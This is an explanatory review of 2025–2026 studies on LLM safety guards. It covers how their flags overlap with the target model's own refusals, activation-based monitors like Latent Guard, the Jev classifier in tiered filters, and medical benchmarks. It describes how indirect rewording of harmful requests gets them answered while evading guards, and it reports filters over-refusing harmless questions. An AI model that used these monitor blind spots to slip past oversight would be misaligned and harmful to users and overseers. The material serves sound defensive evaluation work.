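Suppose a target model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts and answers 20. Guards A and B each flag 80 of the 100, so their detection rates are equal. If A flags exactly the 80 prompts that the target refuses, all 20 harmful answers reach the user, whereas B blocks all 20 if it flags the answered prompts and 60 of the others.

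### One request in three wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, September 2026) measures how well guards do on the prompts that a target model answers. The study starts with 647 harmful requests from three public collections. Each request has three versions, called L1, L2 and L3. One is the original, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote most of the others.

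The labels describe how openly a request states its aim, not how serious the harm is. L1 only implies the aim, L2 states it plainly and L3 states it bluntly, but all three should ask for the same thing. Two people checked 100 sets of versions. One found the meaning unchanged in 97% of them and the other in 100%. They usually agreed that L1 was the least explicit version, but they often put L2 and L3 in the wrong order.

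The main target model was Google's Gemma-4-31B. Karne collected eight replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as answered if an AI judge found harmful help in at least one. The model answered 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, 12 at L3, 71 at L2 and 340 at L1. Only 14 of the original prompts were at L1, so the L1 results describe prompts rewritten for the experiment, not typical harmful traffic.

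Karne tested whether the indirect requests were just milder ones that the target was right to answer, by having two automatic graders compare the replies with the original requests. The target refused 344 requests at L3 but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, both graders rated at least one reply as harmful, and human checkers rated nearly all the replies they saw as harmful.

### Flags on prompts the target would refuse

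Karne tested four purpose-built guards on the prompt text, setting each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages. At L1, the target refused 307 requests and answered 340. Llama Guard 3 flagged about 80 of the refused requests (26%) and about 14 of the answered ones (4%). About 80 of its roughly 94 flags were redundant, because the target refused those requests without the guard.

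The table gives the counts for all four guards. They are based on the slightly more exact detection rates for each of the three collections, so Llama Guard 3 has 81 redundant flags here rather than 80.

| Guard | Flags on the 307 refused requests | Flags on the 340 answered requests | Answered requests missed | Redundant share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 14 | 326 | 85% |
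| Qwen3Guard | 168 | 89 | 251 | 65% |
| WildGuard | 193 | 158 | 182 | 55% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 192 | 188 | 152 | 51% |

Some redundancy is unavoidable. A guard that flagged L1 requests at random would place 47% of its flags on requests the target already refuses, so gpt-oss-safeguard's 51% is close to chance. At L3, where the target refuses 98% of requests, almost every flag is redundant whichever guard the operator uses.

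A more useful comparison is a guard's detection rate on refused requests divided by its rate on answered ones. At L1, gpt-oss-safeguard had the lowest ratio, 1.1, followed by WildGuard with 1.4 and Qwen3Guard with 2.1, while Llama Guard 3 had by far the highest, 6.4. The L1 figure makes gpt-oss-safeguard look somewhat better than it is, since its ratio at L2 was 2.0. It also gave a different verdict on 17% to 25% of requests when Karne repeated the test, so the study uses the majority verdict of three runs.

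When Karne divided the L1 requests into eight groups by type of harm, the four guards' combined ratio was above 1 in every group. So the ratio is probably not above 1 only because the target answers milder topics while the guards flag more serious ones, which could raise it regardless of wording.

The redundant shares are probably a little too high. A prompt counted as refused if none of the eight replies gave harmful help, but a prompt that the target answers 31% of the time would still count as refused about 5% of the time. A persistent user could eventually get an answer to such a prompt. The AI judge also found harmful help less often than the human checkers did, so some of the prompts counted as refused may have been answered.

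Lowering the threshold helps some guards much more than others. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, WildGuard let through 39 of the 344 requests that the target answered only in softer wording, down from 177. Llama Guard 3 still let through 272, down from 321. Karne stresses that the ratio stayed above 1 at every threshold. WildGuard's improvement would matter more to an operator, though few services could accept blocking one ordinary message in ten to get it.

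### Why guards and targets miss the same prompts

Karne attributes the overlap to a shared shortcut, in which both the guard and the target treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this in Qwen3Guard, he measured the average change from L1 to L3 in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. He then added this change to the activations for L1 requests that the target had answered, without changing the text. The share that Qwen3Guard flagged rose from 26% to 100%.

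A random change of the same size had no effect. A change calculated only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that Qwen3Guard was responding to bluntness itself. The experiment covers one guard and one way of altering it, and Karne presents it as consistent with his explanation, not as proof.

If guards share the shortcut, using two of them should help less than an operator might expect. Karne tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors, made up of the four guards and three methods that read the target's activations. When a pair blocked anything either detector flagged, and its total false-alarm rate was held at 1%, no pair did better than the best single guard.

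Defences can overlap in their errors on harmless prompts too. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026), seven defences together wrongly refused 60% of the harmless prompts, compared with the 81% expected if their errors were independent. The overlap limits how many wrong refusals an extra layer adds, but the total is still very high.

Retraining can remove much of the blind spot. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on all three versions of 450 requests and tested it on the rest. Its detection rate on answered L1 requests rose from 24% to 98%, but it began to flag 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in three versions to the training data cut these false alarms to 1.1%, with a detection rate of 89%. However, the retrained guard flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, up from 0.4% before training.

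### Harmfulness and refusal inside a model

The target model's activations might provide a better warning, if they encode that a prompt is harmful even when the model answers it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that this often happens. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and recorded each model's activations at the end of the user's request and again just before the reply, after some fixed formatting text.

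When the model answered a harmful prompt, its representation of that prompt mostly resembled those of other harmful prompts at the end of the request, but resembled those of answered harmless prompts just before the reply. Harmless prompts that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the model represents harmfulness mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly just before the reply.

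They also tested the distinction by altering a model's activations while asking it whether a harmless request could cause harm. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with harmfulness tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them in the direction associated with refusal generally left it at "No".

Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from this finding, needs no separate model. It takes about 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and calculates the average activations for each group at the end of the request. For a new prompt, it then computes

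score = average over layers of [cos(*h*, *μ*₁) − cos(*h*, *μ*₀)]

Here *h* is the prompt's activations in one layer of the model, *μ*₁ is the harmful average and *μ*₀ is the harmless average. The function cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful examples, so Latent Guard flags it. Latent Guard computes the score before the target begins to reply.

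Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that each target had handled wrongly. The table shows the share that each detector classified correctly for three of the five types of prompt:

| Target model | Detector | Harmful, persuasive wording, answered | Harmful, plain wording, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
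| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 41.6% | 93.9% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 6.8% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 65.0% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 17.8% | 59.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 75.0% | 54.6% | 91.6% |

Across all five types and three targets, Latent Guard did better in 11 of 15 comparisons and Llama Guard 3 in three. The harmful prompts are ones that the target answered, which makes this a good test in one respect. But each detector used its own threshold, and the harmless test prompts came from a collection that also supplied some of Latent Guard's harmless examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Latent Guard can fail on prompts unlike its examples.

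Karne also tested Latent Guard. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flagged 24% of the answered L1 requests, six times Llama Guard 3's rate. But it also flagged 66% of the refused ones, so most of its flags were redundant too.

### Detectors compared with the target's own refusal

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, October 2026) tests the 2025 claim on 15 open models. It uses 1,712 harmful prompts, some of which look more acceptable than they are, and 536 harmless prompts that contain alarming words or resemble attacks.

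The team treated each target's refusals as a detector in its own right. The typical target refused 32.1% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each target, the team then set every other detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the target had refused. The table gives medians over the 15 targets and counts only clear differences:

| Detector | Harmful prompts caught | Targets where it beat refusal | Targets where refusal beat it |
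|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own refusal | 32.1% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 22.5% | 0 | 13 |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% | 12 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | 9 | 2 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 23.9% | 1 | 11 |

Latent Guard in its original form reads the end of the request, and it caught fewer harmful prompts than the target model refused. It did much better when the team moved the reading point to just before the reply, but there it may only be detecting that the target is about to refuse.

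Mishra and colleagues compared pairs of models on prompts that only one of the two refused. A score that measured only the harmfulness of the prompt would be the same for both models, so it could not be used to tell which one refused, and the team's statistic would be 0. The statistic was 0.49 for a direct estimate of the model's chance of starting its reply with a refusal. For Latent Guard, it was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply.

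The same pattern appeared across 38 versions of the activation-based detectors. Every version that scored at least 0.25 on this statistic beat the target's refusal on average, and no version that scored at most 0.18 clearly did. The best-performing detectors therefore largely reproduced the target's own decision.

The one exception came when the team set thresholds using only harmless prompts with alarming words. Some detectors that were mostly independent of the target's decision then beat its refusal by about 50 percentage points, but at that threshold one of them also flagged 59% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks.

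### Replacing refusal or adding to it

Mishra and colleagues break the gain from a detector into two parts:

gain = (1 − *q*) × *d*₁ − *q* × (1 − *d*₀)

Here *q* is the share of harmful prompts that the target refuses, *d*₁ is the detector's detection rate on answered prompts and *d*₀ is its rate on refused ones. For Latent Guard just before the reply, the typical values were 0.32, 0.18 and 0.94. Catching answered prompts therefore adds about 12 percentage points, and missing refused ones costs about 2. (The median gain was 7.4 points, because medians of separate quantities do not combine exactly.)

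In the formula, the detector replaces the target's refusal. In a real service, the target can still refuse prompts that the guard misses, so the second part disappears. A guard that is a worse detector than the target's refusal can still be worth adding if it catches some prompts that the target answers.

Llama Guard 3, for example, caught 19% of the answered harmful prompts. With a target that answers 68% of harmful prompts, it would stop about 13 answers per 100 harmful prompts. It would also raise the share of harmless prompts of this difficult kind that the service blocks, from 4.5% to as much as 9%, depending on how much the guard's false alarms overlap with the target's refusals.

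The true benefit may be much smaller. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. In a check of 135 such replies from three targets, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or toned-down answers, or refusals worded in ways the list didn't cover. Karne's definition of an answered prompt is stricter, so the two studies' detection rates on answered prompts are not directly comparable.

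### Where the studies disagree

Mishra and colleagues agree with Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal in different places, but the two groups disagree about whether the harmfulness signal makes a good guard. In Zhao and colleagues' 2025 tests, Latent Guard, which uses that signal, usually did better than Llama Guard 3. In Mishra and colleagues' 2026 tests, Llama Guard 3 caught more harmful prompts than Latent Guard for all 15 target models, by a median of 17 percentage points.

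Much of the difference comes from the harmless prompts. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on ordinary harmless prompts, the activation-based detectors flagged many harmful prompts that the target had answered, much as the 2025 study reported. But at those thresholds, Latent Guard flagged at least 30% of the harmless prompts with misleading wording, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 37%.

Llama Guard 3's poor results on persuasive wording in 2025 were also partly due to its threshold. In the 2026 tests, at its default threshold, it flagged only 11% of the persuasively worded requests whose plain versions it had flagged. But persuasive wording hardly changed how well its scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

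The choice of harmless prompts may also be why Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 in Karne's test, which set thresholds on ordinary messages. This is not certain, because he also used a different target and different layers of the model. His figures are more relevant to a service whose users mostly send everyday requests, and the October figures to one whose users often write crime fiction or ask about computer security.

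The two 2026 studies also explain the shared blind spot differently. Mishra and colleagues accept that blunt wording could explain it when the detector reads at the end of the request. But when the detector reads just before the reply, they argue, it misses the requests the target answers because it is reading the target's decision about whether to answer.

### Choosing a guard for a particular target

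Detection rate can rank two guards in the wrong order for a given target model. In Karne's study, a small classifier that reads Gemma's activations flagged 45% of all L1 requests, while Qwen3Guard flagged 40%. Among the requests that Gemma answered, however, the classifier flagged only 22% and Qwen3Guard flagged 26%. An operator who chose the classifier for its higher overall score would have let through about 14 more of these requests. This difference is small and could be due to chance.

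A count of a candidate's own unethical answers has the same weakness, since it does not involve the target. If the operator used a chat model's refusals as the filter, and that model refused the same prompts as the target, the filter would prevent no harmful answers, however few unethical answers the chat model itself gave.

This is a particular concern when the guard and the target belong to the same model family, because similar training could give them similar blind spots. That is an inference, and neither 2026 study set out to test it. Karne did repeat his test with a target from the same family as Qwen3Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Qwen3Guard's ratio was 1.4 with this target and 2.1 with Gemma, so the pairing showed no extra overlap. But this is weak evidence, because it comes from one pair, the Qwen target answered far more L1 requests (482 of 647), and the other guards' ratios also fell.

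Two studies of models other than guards give mixed evidence on whether related models share more weaknesses. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images and found that errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), however, found that language models trained with the same data recipe did not visibly share more weaknesses to adversarial prompts than models trained with different recipes.

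An operator can measure the overlap directly by sending harmful prompts to the target model and testing each candidate guard on those the target answers. The guards should have equal false-alarm rates on the service's own harmless traffic. The main difficulty is finding enough answered prompts. An operator would need about 1,080 harmful prompts to find 100 that are answered at the rate Gemma answered the requests in their original wording, and about 5,400 at its rate for blunt wording.

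## Filters measured together with the model behind them: Jev and a medical benchmark

Karne and Mishra's team compared guards on prompts after establishing how the target model would respond. A more direct test runs the guard and the target model together, then counts the harmful prompts that still get an answer and the harmless prompts that no longer get one. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports such a test of a new commercial guard.

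### A guard that writes no text

The American company TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026. A developer gives Jev a text, a question about it and a list of possible answers, and Jev returns only a probability for each answer. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. It has not published the architecture or the training data, and it says that Jev is not a large language model.

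*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers on Jev and similar models, all from the first nine days after the release. It found that Jev's clearest advantages were speed and cost. It found no evidence that Jev's kind of output is more accurate than reading the probabilities of fixed labels from an ordinary language model, as Llama Guard's users can.

The selection rule cannot rank a guard like Jev. Jev never answers a user, so it would give no harmful answers to any set of adversarial prompts, however badly it classified them. The operator has to judge it by its verdicts, which depend on the threshold.

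### Three set-ups with the same target model

Cognetti and Krishnamachari used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model from Alibaba, as the target. They give the name of the base version, not the one Alibaba trained for conversation, which may be one reason the target refused so little.

They tested Jev on 970 prompts. The 720 harmful prompts were 520 requests from AdvBench, a public set of plainly worded harmful instructions, and the 200 unsafe questions in XSTest. The other 250 were XSTest's safe questions. None of the harmful prompts used adversarial wording, so the results do not show how Jev would handle attacks.

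Jev gave each prompt a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. The study compares three set-ups:

- With no guard, the target receives every prompt.
- With the input filter, the service blocks every prompt that scores 0.5 or more.
- With the tiered filter, the service blocks prompts that score 0.9 or more and passes those below 0.3 without another check. For scores in between, the target writes an answer, Jev scores the answer without seeing the prompt, and the service blocks the answer if it scores 0.5 or more.

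The target answered each prompt once, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari calculated all three results from the same answers and scores. Random variation in the target's replies therefore cannot explain the differences.

| Set-up | AdvBench prompts answered (of 520) | Unsafe XSTest prompts answered (of 200) | All harmful prompts answered (of 720) | Harmless prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
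| No guard | 349 | 178 | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Input filter | 2 | 15 | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Tiered filter | 3 | 37 | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The input filter stopped almost all the answers to harmful prompts. It flagged 97% of the prompts the target model would have answered and 97% of those it would have refused, so little of this result came from happening to catch the ones it would have answered. But refusals of harmless prompts rose ninefold to 27, and Jev caused 24 of them.

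An operator who counted only how many harmful prompts were answered would choose the input filter over the tiered one. The tiered filter let the model answer 23 more harmful prompts but refused 17 fewer harmless ones.

### Why AdvBench flatters the filter

Jev's average score was 0.98 for AdvBench prompts, 0.87 for XSTest's unsafe prompts and 0.14 for its safe ones. Most AdvBench prompts score so high that the service blocks them at almost any threshold. The number of prompts blocked at the input in the second and third set-ups shows what happens when the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.9:

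| Threshold | AdvBench prompts blocked | Unsafe XSTest prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 517 (99.4%) | 181 (90.5%) | 24 (9.6%) |
| 0.9 | 510 (98.1%) | 151 (75.5%) | 1 (0.4%) |

With AdvBench as the source of harmful prompts, the higher threshold removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only seven more of the 520 harmful prompts. On XSTest, however, the same change raises the number of missed prompts from 19 to 49, almost a quarter of the unsafe questions.

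The unsafe questions in *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) are harder because each is a safe question changed as little as possible to make it unsafe. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A filter that reacts mainly to alarming words cannot tell the two apart.

The combined detection rate of 96.9% therefore depends on the mix of prompts, and would be 95% if the two collections counted equally. Röttger and colleagues caution that their unsafe questions are meant to check the results on the safe ones and are not a full test of safety. A service's real detection rate could therefore be lower than either figure.

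Jev's detection rate was much lower on a different task. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested Jev on about 42,000 prompt injections and other attempts to override a system's instructions. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev missed 64.9% of the attacks and flagged 4.8% of the harmless inputs. The team tried only one wording of its question to Jev, and another might have worked better.

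### What the second check adds

The tiered filter differs from the input filter in two ways: its upper threshold is higher, and it checks some of the answers. The study's other results make it possible to separate the two effects:

| Set-up | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter, threshold 0.5 | 17 | 27 | 0 |
| Input filter, threshold 0.765 | 33 | 10 | 0 |
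| Input filter, threshold 0.9 | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Tiered filter, original thresholds | 40 | 10 | 79 |
| Tiered filter, tuned thresholds | 27 | 10 | 28 |

The tiered filter refused fewer harmless prompts only because of its higher threshold. That threshold alone would have cut refusals from 27 to 4. The check on answers then raised them to 10, but it also stopped seven answers to harmful prompts.

That is a poor trade-off, because the check hardly distinguished between harmful and harmless prompts. It blocked 7 of the 36 answers to harmful prompts that reached it (19%) and 6 of the 43 answers to harmless ones (14%). A plain input filter with a threshold of 0.765 refused as many harmless prompts as the original tiered filter and let seven fewer harmful ones through.

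Individual cases show what the second check is meant to do. The input filter blocked the question "What is suicide?", which scored 0.59. Under the tiered filter, the target answered the question, and the user received the answer because it scored 0.03. A question about staging a massacre for a television show scored 0.41 and passed the input filter, but the tiered filter blocked the answer, which scored 0.64.

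Tuning the tiered filter's thresholds to 0.60 and 0.78 for prompts and 0.43 for answers reduced the number of harmful prompts it let through from 40 to 27, without increasing refusals and with about a third as many checks. However, Cognetti and Krishnamachari used the same 970 prompts to choose these thresholds from many combinations and to measure the result, which favours the more adjustable system.

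Tiered systems can also fail because the second reviewer is poorly configured. In Lan and colleagues' test, a first guard handled the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to GPT-5.5, which judged the input rather than an answer. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, the system had to send GPT-5.5 at least 91.8% of all inputs, whichever of three guards came first. It also blocked 41% to 46% of harmless inputs.

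Most of those false alarms probably came from GPT-5.5. The team had set its threshold to avoid misses, accepting almost any number of false alarms, and GPT-5.5 flagged 98.6% of the harmless inputs among the examples used to set that threshold. It also took 3.9 seconds per input on average, compared with 0.2 for Jev, so a first tier that forwards nine in ten inputs to GPT-5.5 saves little time.

A tiered filter also needs a guard whose scores vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. By then the verdict is almost always settled, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were practically zero or one. That leaves no middle tier and almost nothing for an operator to adjust. With its false-alarm rate held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its detection rate.

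### Thresholds on new prompts

In one test on held-out prompts, Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of the harmless ones to be refused, and tested the filters on the other 40%. The input filter and the tiered filter each let 2.8% of harmful prompts through to an answer and refused 14.0% of harmless ones. The tuning had removed the tiered filter's second check, leaving it with a single threshold.

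The refusal rate of 14% is above the 10% limit, but the test had only about 100 harmless prompts. A filter with a true rate of 10% would refuse 14 or more of them about 12% of the time. Some overshoot is also likely, because tuning pushes the threshold as close to the limit as the first set of prompts allows. An operator who must stay below a fixed rate should therefore aim well under it or tune on many more harmless prompts.

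Other studies of Jev confirm that 0.5 is not necessarily the best threshold. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tuned the threshold on 1,000 examples for each task. For finding adversarial prompts in ToxicChat, the best threshold was 0.85, which raised the F1 score on new messages from 0.717 to 0.833. For finding toxic messages in the same collection, tuning made almost no difference.

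*Just Ask Jev* (2026) found the opposite tendency in 31 tests of whether Jev can detect misbehaviour by AI systems. The best threshold in these tests was typically 0.35. Jev usually ranked the examples roughly correctly, but its average score differed from the true share of positive examples by a median of 12.5 percentage points, so a score of 0.5 did not mean an even chance that an example was positive.

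A few labelled examples from the service's own traffic can correct much of this. In the same study, replacing the threshold of 0.5 with one fitted to ten labelled examples raised the median F1 score from 0.706 to 0.793. The gain came mostly from tests in which Jev flagged too little, so it may be smaller elsewhere.

### Checking the keyword labels by hand

The counts of "answered" prompts in the Jev study are not counts of harmful answers. The software treated a reply as a refusal if it was empty or contained one of 14 phrases, and as an answer otherwise. One of the two researchers then read three groups of replies to see how often this was right:

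| Replies checked | Number checked | Label or block was right | Label or block was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts "answered" without a guard (random sample) | 40 | 34 contained harmful content | 6 were safe |
| Answers that the tiered filter blocked at the output | 13 | 7 contained harmful content | 6 were safe |
| Harmless prompts "refused" without a guard | 3 | 2 were refusals | 1 was an ordinary answer |

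If 85% of the 527 answers were harmful, the unguarded target's harmful-answer rate was about 62%, not 73%. Only 40 replies were checked, so the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 68%. Even then, the filter would have prevented hundreds of harmful answers, so the main result holds.

The uncertainty matters more for the small numbers. The 40 replies came from the unguarded target, so the 85% may not apply to the 17 prompts that got past the input filter. Jev gave those prompts low scores, so the answers may have been milder. Harmful answers could also be undercounted, because a reply that contains a refusal phrase and then gives harmful help would count as a refusal. The researchers did not check for such replies among the replies to harmful prompts.

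Röttger and colleagues had found both kinds of error when they compared a keyword list with hand labels. An early Mistral model with no safety instruction refused 36% of the unsafe questions fully or partly, but the list detected refusals in only 7.5%. GPT-4 refused 8.4% of the safe questions fully or partly, but the list reported 13.2%. It counted one helpful answer as a refusal because GPT-4 had begun by saying it was sorry to hear about the user's hamster.

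Despite these errors, the list ranked the models in broadly the same order as the human labels, but it is too crude to distinguish set-ups that differ by ten prompts.

Six of the 13 blocked answers were safe, which is harder to dismiss as a labelling problem because the researcher was checking Jev's own decisions. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier finding that the second check barely told harmful prompts from harmless ones.

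### One harmful prompt in a thousand

Almost three quarters of the prompts in the Jev study were harmful. In most services, the share is far smaller, and this changes what a block means. If *π* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

precision = *π* × *r* / (*π* × *r* + (1 − *π*) × *f*)

At a threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts, so *r* is 96.9%. It blocked 24 of the 250 harmless ones, so *f* is 9.6%. (The refusal rate of 10.8% in the main results includes the target's own three.) Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the service receives 100,000 prompts:

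| | Prompts | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 9,590 | 90,310 |

Only 97 of the 9,687 blocks (1%) are correct. In the study, 97% of the blocks were correct, even though the error rates were the same.

The choice between the set-ups also looks different at this scale. With the tiered filter, about three more harmful prompts would be answered than with the input filter, and about 6,800 fewer harmless prompts would be refused. That makes the tiered filter an easy choice for a service that answers questions about cooking, but perhaps not for one that might help somebody make a weapon.

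These figures are too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Röttger and colleagues designed the harmless questions to cause false alarms. The questions fall into ten types, with 25 of each. Some use a word with a second, dangerous meaning, or a figure of speech such as "kill time". Others are about violence in video games, the definition of a crime or a historical atrocity. One type is about why real groups of people cannot do nonsensical things. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that users would rarely write some of these.

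Suppose instead that only one harmless prompt in 20 resembles XSTest's questions, and that Jev never flags the others by mistake. The false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.5%, and about 17% of the blocks would be correct, rather than 1%. Most of the blocked prompts would still be harmless.

The false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the blocks to be correct. A test with 250 harmless prompts is too small to establish this. Even with no false alarms, an operator would need about 3,000 ordinary prompts to be reasonably sure that the true rate was that low. Most services have plenty of harmless traffic to test on, and checking it with Jev would cost a few cents.

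### Four guards on medical questions

Medical questions are hard to filter because harmless and harmful ones often concern the same drugs. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedHarm, a set of 1,100 harmful medical queries in ten categories, including overdose, covert poisoning and suicide. Language models drafted the queries, and people with medical training removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest. About 40% are framed as professional or forensic questions.

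The harmless set consists of 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the American medical licensing exam. The team used four guards as input filters. Its paper gives two different sets of false-alarm rates, one in the main results and one in an appendix:

| Guard | Detection rate | False-alarm rate, main results | False-alarm rate, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 98.6% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
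| ShieldGemma-2B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 3.8% | not given |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, so they would rank as equals if we counted only misses. Llama Guard raised more false alarms in both versions, but the size of the gap is unclear. False alarm rates of 6.4% for Llama Guard and 1.3% for ShieldGemma would be a strong reason to prefer ShieldGemma, whereas rates of 7.4% and 5.3% could still differ by chance.

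The main results also list 1,044 blocked queries for ShieldGemma, which would be a detection rate of 94.9%. The higher figure is probably right. At 94.9%, ShieldGemma would have missed 56 queries, and the weakest target model would likely have given harmful answers to a few dozen of them, but the team reports only about two harmful answers.

These detection rates are surprisingly high compared with Young's test of ten guards, in which Llama Guard 3 1B caught 58% of the harmful prompts and ShieldGemma-2B caught 45%. The medical queries may be easier to recognise, since the lethal aim is explicit in many of them despite their professional tone, and the guards also had different instructions in the two studies. Either way, a guard's detection rate in one field is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

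The false-alarm rate in a hospital may be higher than the measured rates. Exam questions usually describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment, and few sound like requests for help with a poisoning. The paper's examples of wrongly blocked questions are closer to what a clinician might ask. One is about relieving breathing distress at the end of life, and another about preventing sedatives from suppressing breathing in intensive care.

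### How a guard can lower the quality of refusals

Li and colleagues also measured each guard together with several target models. A language model judged every reply on several scales. The table shows two of them, the harmful-answer rate and "safe helpfulness", a score from 0 to 100 for replies that avoid harmful detail and also give useful guidance:

| Target model | Harmful-answer rate: no guard | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service | Safe helpfulness: no guard | Llama Guard | OpenAI's service |
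|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 96.2 | 1.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 0.1% | 18.5% | 81.3 | 1.3 | 37.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 0.1% | 22.9% | 65.3 | 1.3 | 33.2 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 34.0% | 37.6 | 1.3 | 19.7 |

Llama Guard almost eliminated harmful answers from every target model, including OpenBioLLM, a medical model. OpenAI's service flagged 46% of the queries but reduced Qwen's harmful answers by only about a tenth, because Qwen already handled most of the flagged queries safely.

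Safe helpfulness fell sharply with Llama Guard because the query never reached Llama-3.1, and the user got a standard refusal that scored zero. Without the guard, Llama-3.1 typically declined to give the dangerous details but then offered something useful, such as a general safety principle or advice to see a doctor.

Almost all of the fall comes from Llama Guard blocking queries. It let 1.4% of them through, and 1.4% of 96.2 is 1.3. Any input filter with a standard refusal would have the same effect, and the more harmful queries it caught, the lower the score would be, down to zero if it caught every query in MedHarm.

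The team's separate score for whether a refusal prevents harm and explains the reason for refusing did not fall, and for Llama-3.1 it rose from 98.1 to 99.8. The paper's definition gives a bare refusal only half marks, so the judge apparently accepted the standard message as a sufficient explanation. An operator could therefore conclude that filtering improves refusals or ruins them, depending on which of the two scores they use.

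Losing the guidance matters only for some users. Someone planning to poison a relative has no claim to a helpful reply, but someone asking about an overdose may be in danger, and directing them to emergency help is much better than a blank refusal. The operator could write a different refusal for each category of harm the guard reports, or let the guard warn the target model, as in Bergeron. Li and colleagues did not test either option.

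The guard's benefit also varied greatly with the model behind it. In front of Mistral, Llama Guard prevented about 427 harmful answers to the 1,100 queries. In front of Llama-3.1, it prevented about 16 and would have blocked just as many harmless clinical questions. The figure of 16 is also uncertain, because the judge disagreed with human reviewers on 9% of a sample of 200 replies.

### An output filter for colonoscopy advice

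Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between weak and strong target models, this time with an output filter. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* tested whether chat models could answer patients' questions from a hospital's written instructions. Before a colonoscopy, patients must follow a diet, stop some medicines and drink a laxative on a schedule, and many make mistakes.

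Each model played both the patient and the adviser in short conversations, with no real patients involved, and medically trained raters marked the adviser's answers. The raters counted an error as harmful if following the advice could plausibly spoil the preparation, break a rule on medicines or fasting, or lead to a cancelled procedure. The questions were all innocent, so "harmful" here does not refer to unethical requests, and an input filter would have been useless.

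The filter was DeepSeek-R1, another language model, which compared each answer with the instructions. If it judged an answer incorrect, the software replaced the answer with advice to contact the patient's doctor or clinic. The researchers applied the filter afterwards to the answers that people had already marked:

| Target model | Answers | Answers with an error: before | After | Answers with a harmful error: before | After |
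|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 80 | 27 | 33 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 52 | 29 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 23 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 231 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 9 |

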